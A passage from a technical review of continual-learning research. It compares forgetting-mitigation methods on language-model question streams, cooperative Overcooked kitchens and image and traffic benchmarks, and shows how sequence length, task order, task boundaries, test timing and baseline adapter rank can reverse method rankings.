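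This fits Marek and colleagues' view that avoiding forgetting requires both a signal about old data and spare capacity. However, shared LoRA probably has enough raw storage. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models hold 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A random four-character value from 62 symbols takes about 24 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, all 10,000 values would need about 120,000 parameters. A rank-32 pair for a single 2,560 by 2,560 matrix already has 164,000 entries, and the adapter covers seven matrices in each layer. The estimates come from fully trained models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the limit is how freely the weights can change.

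Rehearsal on examples the model generates may also amplify any improvement in retention. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods depend on how well the model can reproduce the original knowledge. If merging helps a model retain more after task 40, the rehearsal examples it generates for task 41 contain fewer mistakes, and this benefit carries into every later round.

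Self-distillation helped considerably without rehearsal, but it lowered performance on Real-QA by 6.7 points when combined with rehearsal. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. Self-distillation is still useful where rehearsal is not an option. Together with Synaptic Intelligence and merging, it averaged 18.9% across the three streams without rehearsal, more than twice what rehearsal achieved alone.

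Other methods also avoid rehearsal but merge more selectively. *Merge before Forget* (2025) treats continual learning as a series of merges into one shared LoRA. *ChainLoRA* (2026) starts each task from a copy of the previous adapter, penalises drift away from it and combines everything into a single adapter after training. It performed best of the rehearsal-free methods its developers compared on their long stream. Merging in the Johns Hopkins study simply adds up the updates, and on its own it retained 4% or less.

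### How a weight penalty misfires after a merge

Synaptic Intelligence stores a reference value and an importance score for every entry of the LoRA matrices. Those entries no longer exist after a merge, but Zhang and colleagues' implementation still applies the stored numbers to the new entries in the same positions.

Suppose a layer's matrices A and B have one entry each. Task 1 ends with A = 2 and B = 0.5, an update of 1, which merging adds to the main weight. The new pair then starts at, say, A = −1 and B = 0, but the penalty still pulls it towards the stored references of 2 and 0.5. If the pair reached them, the layer would apply task 1's update twice.

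The damage was visible only on Symbol-QA, where Synaptic Intelligence gained 3.4 points with shared LoRA but lost 2.7 with merged LoRA. Adding self-distillation as well sometimes stopped the model from learning new tasks. With both, accuracy straight after training averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, while most other methods reached 99% or more. On the two natural-language streams, the Synaptic Intelligence penalty helped equally with or without merging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a misplaced penalty does more harm on Symbol-QA because arbitrary symbol pairs offer less structure for later tasks to reuse.

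A penalty can avoid the mismatch by scoring the entries of the full weight matrix, whose positions keep their meaning after a merge. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, built a version of EWC on this principle. It merges after each task and penalises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\big[(BA)_{ij}\big]^2$$

where F holds the accumulated importance of each full-matrix entry. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, this reached 87.9% final accuracy, against 86.4% with separate penalties on the two LoRA matrices and 83.0% with none. With 20 tasks, its lead over unprotected LoRA grew from 5 points to 11. Zheng and colleagues went no further than 20 tasks, and they expect the importance estimates to become less accurate as the sequence grows.

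### O-LoRA and general ability

Zhang and colleagues tested O-LoRA separately because its storage grows with every task. Alone, it kept 1.8% on Symbol-QA, 5.5% on LLM-QA and 13.9% on Real-QA, where it narrowly beat rehearsal alone. At rank 32, a hundred tasks need more directions than the model's layers have, so some overlap was unavoidable.

O-LoRA and rehearsal retained different things on Real-QA. The accuracies below come from the study's final scores and its scores on the most recent 50 tasks:

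| Method | First 50 tasks | Last 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA alone | 10.5% | 17.3% |
| Rehearsal alone | 1.1% | 23.9% |

O-LoRA therefore retained more from old tasks and less from recent ones. Its advantage on old tasks shrank to under 3 points on LLM-QA and vanished on Symbol-QA, so part of that advantage may come from general knowledge that helped with real questions.

O-LoRA helped little when used in combinations of methods. For each of the three streams, the researchers took the combination that their preliminary search had selected and replaced merged LoRA with O-LoRA. Final accuracy changed by −3.3, +1.0 and +1.6 points, and the two gains were well within the variation between seeds. Sequential OSRM, which starts each new adapter in the input directions that earlier tasks used least, lowered accuracy on all three streams.

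The choice mattered much more for the abilities the model had before training. Zhang and colleagues measured these with three mathematics tests and MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original model averaged 69.4%. After 100 tasks, the selected combinations scored:

| Stream | Merged LoRA | O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-QA | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| Real-QA | 13.4% | 28.8% |

After Symbol-QA, every version averaged below 8%, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux was near the 25% expected from guessing. Detaching O-LoRA's adapters recovers the original model but discards everything learned in the 100 tasks.

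The rehearsal data probably explain some of this loss. The model generates them from a special token that begins every training example, so they imitate the question-and-answer tasks and do nothing to preserve the model's mathematical ability. Marek and colleagues instead generated text that resembled the original pretraining data, which almost eliminated forgetting on general tests after a single round of fine-tuning. They also found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more training steps. It is unknown whether either remedy would still work after a hundred rounds.

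The study measures recall of trained questions, so a model that answers one correctly might still fail on a paraphrase. It uses one language model, and the main comparison uses one order of tasks. Results with rehearsal vary a good deal between seeds. In one combination, lowering the randomness of the generated text from 1.5 to 0.7 left the mean at about 21% but raised the standard deviation from 2.1 to 7.9 points. One of the three runs at 0.7 reached 30.3%, which would have looked like a large improvement if it had been the only run.

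### Eight methods in cooperative kitchens

MEAL, the Overcooked benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, compares eight methods on sequences of 20 kitchens, with five seeds. The agents know which kitchen they are in, and each kitchen has its own output layer. Easy kitchens are six or seven tiles across, while hard ones are ten or eleven and have walls that often prevent an agent from cooking alone.

In the table, a score of 1 is again the best a single agent could achieve. Forgetting is the average fraction by which a kitchen's score falls after training on it ends, with extra weight on early drops. Negative transfer again means learning more slowly than agents that start from scratch.

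| Method | Score, easy | Score, medium | Score, hard | Forgetting, easy | Transfer, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Online Memory Aware Synapses | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
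| A-GEM | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| ER-ACE | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

PackNet, which freezes a share of the weights for each task, had the highest score at every difficulty level and no measurable forgetting, though its lead over online EWC was within the margin of error on medium kitchens. The weight penalties kept old skills but slowed new learning, except for the online version of Memory Aware Synapses on harder kitchens. It learned faster there than the other penalties but forgot much more, so it fell from second place to seventh.

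A-GEM, which uses stored experience to check each training step, was the only method that learned easy kitchens faster than agents starting from scratch, but it forgot much of what it learned. Its buffer held 100,000 game steps. If split evenly, that was about 5,000 per kitchen by the end, compared with 100 million steps of training on each. ER-ACE trains directly on its buffer, with a loss that treats old and new data differently. It forgot less than A-GEM but learned more slowly and ended with lower scores.

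The ranking depends partly on the algorithm that trains the agents. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the comparison on easy kitchens with two other training algorithms. With HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another, online EWC rose to 1.80 and PackNet scored 1.63. Plain fine-tuning failed with all three algorithms, while PackNet and the two online penalties performed strongly with all of them.

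PackNet has done worse on Continual World, a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks, where *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports zero forgetting but an average performance of only 0.29. An agent can forget nothing and still perform poorly if it learned poor solutions.

Of the eight methods, Tomilin and colleagues ran only EWC and online EWC on 100 kitchens, where online EWC, the decayed version, scored far higher. PackNet's lead over 20 tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare over 100. Under Mallya and Lazebnik's pruning rule, PackNet would have 0.2% of its weights free after 20 tasks and practically none after 100. Gentler pruning schedules exist, but choosing one requires knowing roughly how many tasks will arrive.

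### Conclusions that hold in both domains

Plain sequential training fails in both domains, even though the language model learns each new question-and-answer task almost perfectly. Giving each task fresh parameters also helps little in either domain unless something protects the shared ones. In the language study, fresh LoRA matrices added less than three points without rehearsal or another safeguard. In reinforcement learning, Tomilin and colleagues kept the kitchen fixed and paired one agent with eight cooking partners in turn. Separate output layers for each partner helped online EWC, especially in the harder layouts, but did not help plain fine-tuning, which kept overwriting the shared layers.

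High retention scores can also hide losses in both domains. The language model retained its answers but lost most of its mathematical ability. In the kitchens, agents trained with EWC kept delivering soup but divided the work differently. On easy kitchens, forgetting was 0.01 when measured by score but 0.58 when measured by how differently the two agents behaved.

Weight penalties failed in opposite ways in the two settings. In the reinforcement learning kitchens, EWC retained old skills but blocked new ones. In the language study, Synaptic Intelligence with shared LoRA learned each task to at least 95% but then forgot it. The language study used a single penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have helped the model retain old tasks but made new ones harder to learn, as in the kitchens.

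PackNet would not work unmodified in the language study, because the model has no task label to select the matching weights. The penalties' strong results in the kitchens also depend on knowing the task. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the separate output layers with one shared layer, scores fell to about a third for EWC, Memory Aware Synapses and ER-ACE. Removing the task label from the network's input made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the separate layers that the label selects.

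Rehearsal was the most useful single addition on two of the three streams in the language study, but in the kitchens both methods with a buffer did worse than online EWC. The comparison is uneven because the language method generates text for a memory test, while the kitchen methods store a tiny sample of game experience.

Online EWC is the only one of these methods with 100-task results in both domains. In the kitchens, its importance scores decayed by a tenth with each task, and it reached 1.45 on easy layouts. In the language study, the scores did not decay, and it kept between 1.0% and 4.5%. The difference in results could come from the decay, the separate output layers or the tasks themselves.

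## How the design of the test changes the ranking

Online EWC came close to the best score in the kitchens but kept less than 5% of its answers in the language study. The two domains differ in many ways, but a researcher can also reverse a ranking within one domain by changing the number of tasks, their order or boundaries, the time of testing, or the size of a baseline's adapter.

### When ten tasks predict a hundred

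Running every candidate method for 100 tasks takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to choose among them using shorter sequences. Before their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested 90 configurations of their four mechanisms this way. They kept the best 45 after 10 tasks, 23 after 20 and 10 after 50, and ran only those last ten for all 100. This took 28% of the training that 90 full runs would have needed. They made the first cut after ten tasks because trial runs over five had shown little difference between the configurations.

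They then checked the early ranking using the 17 combinations that appeared both in the search and in the final experiment, which retrained them from scratch for 100 tasks in a different order. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely, was 0.93 on Symbol-QA, 0.95 on LLM-QA and 0.90 on Real-QA. On average, a combination moved less than two places.

This agreement is what one would expect if each method loses a constant share of its knowledge with every new task. Suppose a model learns each task perfectly and then forgets at a constant rate, with a half-life of h tasks. Its final accuracy is

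$$A_T=\frac{1-\rho^{T}}{T(1-\rho)},\qquad \rho=2^{-1/h}$$

| Half-life | Final accuracy, 10 tasks | Final accuracy, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 20% | 2% |
| 4 tasks | 52% | 6% |
| 19 tasks | 85% | 27% |
| 32 tasks | 91% | 41% |

The methods rank in the same order at every test length, but the gap between the best two grows from 6 points after ten tasks to 14 after a hundred. A short test can therefore separate weak methods from strong ones, but it is a poor way to choose between two strong ones.

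Noise makes that choice harder, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. On Symbol-QA, the search ranked the combination of all four mechanisms first with 23.4%, one point ahead of the same combination without Synaptic Intelligence. In the final experiment, the full combination fell to 18.5%, while the runner-up scored 23.2%.

The assumption of a constant rate fails when a method uses something up or accumulates something as tasks arrive. In the kitchens, EWC and online EWC were level at ten tasks, but at a hundred they scored 0.23 and 1.45 because EWC had become too rigid to learn new tasks. A search that kept only the better method after ten kitchens would have kept EWC. Among image methods, MoAL was level with TUNA at ten tasks and 23 points behind at 50.

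Few of the methods in the language search could fail this way. Zhang and colleagues left out O-LoRA, so the high correlations are not evidence about methods that run out of directions. The weight penalties they tested accumulated importance, but the model still averaged at least 86% on new tasks, so stiffness never dominated the results.

Researchers can often calculate in advance the number of tasks beyond which a short test is no longer informative. For example, O-LoRA at rank 32 uses all the dimensions of a layer of width 2,560 after 80 tasks, far more than a ten-task test covers. The calculation is harder for a router or a set of prompt keys, because errors grow gradually with the number of alternatives, so researchers need a longer run to measure them.

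### The month of the test and the size of the baseline

Choi compared two methods on a 24-month stream of Wikidata facts. One rehearsed the full history every month in a rank-8 adapter, while the other used less compute by rehearsing it only every six months. Which one led depended on the month of the test. Monthly rehearsal led by 4.9 points at month 23, but the periodic method led by 13.1 points at month 24, just after it had relearned everything.

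Periodic relearning led monthly rehearsal by an average of 4.0 points over the whole stream, but by more than three times as much in the final month. Monthly rehearsal was ahead in nine of the 24 months, always in the last two or three months before a relearning. Testing only in the final month would also hide the differences between relearning schedules. Intervals of 3, 6 and 12 months all divide 24, so all three variants had just relearned the history and ended at about 0.97, although the longer intervals had retained much less over the whole stream.

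The second reversal came from the baseline's capacity. Monthly rehearsal had to fit up to 4,739 facts into a rank-8 adapter. Choi repeated the comparison with larger ranks and left the periodic method unchanged. These are the periodic method's leads in percentage points, where a negative number means that monthly rehearsal was ahead:

| Rank of the rehearsal adapter | Lead at month 24 | Average lead | Months in which the periodic method led |
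|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +13.1 | +4.0 | 15 |
| 16 | +6.9 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 32 | +1.6 | −6.7 | 6 |
| 64 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 4 |
| 72 | −0.4 | −9.3 | 1 |

At ranks 16 and 32, a test at month 24 puts the wrong method first. At ranks 64 and 72, it shows a tie, although rehearsal is actually nine points ahead. Testing in the final month favoured the periodic method by 8 to 9 points at every rank, so a larger baseline does not remove the effect of timing.

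The results for ranks 16 to 64 come from single runs, but the reversal between ranks 8 and 72 held over three runs and also appeared on a second language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On that model, the periodic method was ahead by an average of 5.0 points at rank 8 and behind by 11.6 points at rank 72. Question wording also affected the ranking at rank 16, where rehearsal was ahead on questions worded as in training but slightly behind on paraphrases. Rehearsal's accuracy on facts that had not changed fell from 0.739 at rank 8 to 0.682 at rank 72, though this was still above the periodic method's 0.646.

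Rank 8 is a conventional setting, so it would not have looked unfair to a reader. The choice of which layers to train is also easy to overlook. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compares online EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, Learning without Forgetting, Dark Experience Replay and the original gradient episodic memory on five image datasets, each with 11 random task orders. On all five, the ranking depended strongly on how much of the network the researchers trained.

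### One memory budget, one pass and mixed classes

Published evaluations also differ in what each method may store and how long it may train. Li and colleagues put 19 algorithms into their LibContinual library to run them all under the same conditions. The algorithms cover weight and output penalties, rehearsal, gradient projection, separate modules, and prompts and other methods built on pretrained features. The researchers then removed three assumptions that they consider unrealistically generous.

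The first is that memory is free or comparable between methods. Some methods store images, while others store features, copies of the model, extra parameters or prompts, and many papers treat this as a detail. The library converts everything to megabytes and can set one limit for all. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. At four bytes per number, and 3,072 bytes for an uncompressed CIFAR-100 image, the storage comes to:

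| What the method stores | Megabytes | Equivalent number of CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer of 2,000 images | 6 | 2,000 |
| DualPrompt's task prompts and keys, 100 tasks | 19 | 6,100 |
| CaRE's added parameters, 100 tasks | 364 | 118,000 |
| RanPAC's feature matrix | 400 | 130,000 |
| EWC's two numbers per weight, 86 million weights | 688 | 224,000 |

The CIFAR-100 training set has 50,000 images and takes 154 megabytes. RanPAC is classed as a method that keeps no old data, but its matrix takes about 400 megabytes, more than twice the space of the whole training set. With photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, 400 megabytes would hold only about 2,700 uncompressed images, which would change the comparison considerably. DualPrompt's memory grows with the number of tasks, while an image buffer stays the same size, so DualPrompt may fit a budget easily at ten tasks but reach its limit at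 several hundred.

The second assumption is that a learner can go through each task's data many times. In the library's single-pass test, it sees each small batch, typically ten examples, only once. This removes most of the usual training steps, and the model can forget the start of a task before it reaches the end. Some methods would no longer work as described, such as CLARE, which uses five passes to identify the weights a task needs before training them.

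The third is that the classes within a task are alike. A standard sequence splits one dataset into tasks, or uses a different dataset for each task, and a model can use the general look of an image as a clue to its task. Li and colleagues instead pool the classes of several datasets and assign them to tasks at random, so that one task might contain a handwritten digit, a frog and a shirt. This mixing should be hardest on methods that summarise each task with a single key.

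Many of the 19 methods lost a significant amount of accuracy under these conditions, which suggests that published scores may not carry over to real systems. But the results are about training conditions rather than the number of tasks. A method that handles a single pass over ten tasks may still run out of capacity at a hundred.

### Task order

Most experiments put the tasks in a random order. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, tested all 24 possible orders of four tasks. In each task, a network predicts where road users will go in a different setting (merging in a city, merging on a highway, intersections or roundabouts). They trained networks with plain fine-tuning and with three methods that have a memory of 2,000 records, three times in each order, for 288 runs. The main error is the distance in metres between the true end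 point and the closest prediction, measured just after the network learns each task.

Task order accounted for 71% of the variation in this error, and the choice of algorithm for 1%. Nearly all of the order effect came from the first task. City merging has only 5,378 records, and every other task has at least nine times as many. Networks that started with city merging missed by 21.5 metres on average after that task, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for networks that started with another task. After the last task, the error on city merging was about one metre wherever it came in the sequence.

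Two of the task orders, which differed only in their last two tasks, ranked the four algorithms in exactly opposite ways. These rankings came mostly from luck on the first task, which both orders shared, so the reversal is not strong evidence that order decides the winner. When the researchers left out the first stage, order explained 26% of the variation and chance differences between repeated runs explained 52%.

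A bad start also distorts backward transfer. In this study, backward transfer is an average over all stages, and the error right after the first task has a weight of 11/18, or 61%. A network that begins with an error of 21 metres and later recovers therefore appears to improve greatly on old tasks. The weight falls to 31% with ten tasks and 5% with a hundred, so the distortion is smaller in long sequences. Final error was a more dependable measure. By this measure, the best algorithm beat the second best by more than the typical variation between runs in 16 or 17 of the 24 task orders, compared with 2 to 11 for the other measures.

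Order can matter for rehearsal methods in classification too. Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, report a standard deviation of 5.6 for a strong rehearsal method over 120 orders. Their method groups a few tasks at a time, trains on every order within the group and keeps the best result. It then merges that into a slower-changing model, penalizing changes that would raise the loss on old tasks. This reduced the standard deviation by 33% to 68% on handwritten digits and 17% to 21% on CIFAR-100. But with groups of three, the learner trains on each task six times and holds three tasks' data at once, so a fair baseline should get the same extra training and access to data.

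The best task order may also depend on the network. Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained networks to tell vehicles from reptiles and to identify ten specific kinds of vehicle and reptile, testing both orders. A deep network, ResNet-18, forgot less when it learned the broad categories first, and a small one forgot less when it learned the specific kinds first. EWC made little difference in either case. These results come from single runs with two tasks, so they are only suggestive.

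CaRE's accuracy, by contrast, barely changed with the order of the classes. The tasks in its test were equal in size and had similar mixtures of classes, and its backbone was pretrained. Large order effects are more likely when tasks differ greatly in size or difficulty and the network is trained from scratch.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

Many real streams have no tasks at all. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, took 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech university internet provider and trained a network to forecast the next ten minutes. They cut the records into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks, and kept the model and training budget the same. These are the average errors, where lower is better:

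| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Rehearsal | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

EWC was the worst of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the best with 44-day tasks, though only just ahead of Learning without Forgetting. The evidence for this reversal is weak because the gaps in the first two columns are small and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Errors in different columns are also on different scales, because the researchers divided the target in each task by its largest training value, which depends on where the task begins and ends. The change in forgetting is harder to dismiss. With plain fine-tuning, forgetting was 0.08 for the shortest tasks and 5.71 for the longest, so a sequence with fewer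 tasks produced far more forgetting.

Based on such results, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, object more generally that experience is a continuous stream and the experimenter chooses how to divide it into tasks. No task size is the natural one, since moving about, running and extending a leg are all reasonable units of the same behaviour. In their test, a small network learned to imitate another whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, keeping the total training the same. With more tasks, the network did worse on parts of the path unlike the final task and better on parts that resembled it.

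The objection applies most strongly to measures of forgetting, which compare scores before and after a boundary. If training never uses the boundaries, moving them cannot change the final model, but it can change its forgetting score. Many methods do use the boundaries in training, so moving them can change the model too. With a decay of 0.9 per task, online EWC shrinks the first task's importance scores to 39% of their original size by the end of ten tasks. If the experimenter cuts the same data into 100 tasks and keeps the same decay, the scores from the first tenth of the data shrink to less than 0.01%.

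According to Korte and colleagues, comparing learners on a fixed benchmark shows differences between them, but the result applies only to that benchmark unless researchers also describe the stream and how it was cut. Final accuracy on a fixed test set is the safer measure, and class averages from a frozen backbone remain a useful reference.

### What a fair long comparison would report

A fair comparison needs several sequence lengths, and at least one should go past the point where a method's free weights, directions or stored examples are expected to run short. It also helps to lengthen the sequence both by splitting the same classes into more tasks and by adding new classes.

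Researchers should publish the accuracy after every task and note when each method merges, relearns or rehearses. Choi proposes fixing a range of test times, adapter sizes and question wordings in advance, and declaring a winner only if it leads across the whole range. Otherwise, the results should show the conditions under which each method wins. A single score from the Wikidata stream would have misled anyone choosing a method.

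Comparisons should report memory in megabytes at each number of tasks, including statistics and copies of the model. Compute should include generating rehearsal examples and trying several task orders. Every method should get the same amount of compute, as in the tests by Prabhu and colleagues.

Every baseline should get as many tuning trials as the new method, and these trials should vary its capacity, such as the rank of its adapter. They should also be long enough, since the penalty strengths that Ramakrishnan and colleagues tuned on six people did not carry over to 27. Zhang and colleagues tuned on one task order and reported results on another, so a method could not win because its settings suited a particular order.

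The number of runs matters less than how a researcher divides them among task orders. Running ten orders once each takes as much compute as running one order ten times, but it captures the variation that comes from the order as well as the chance variation in training.
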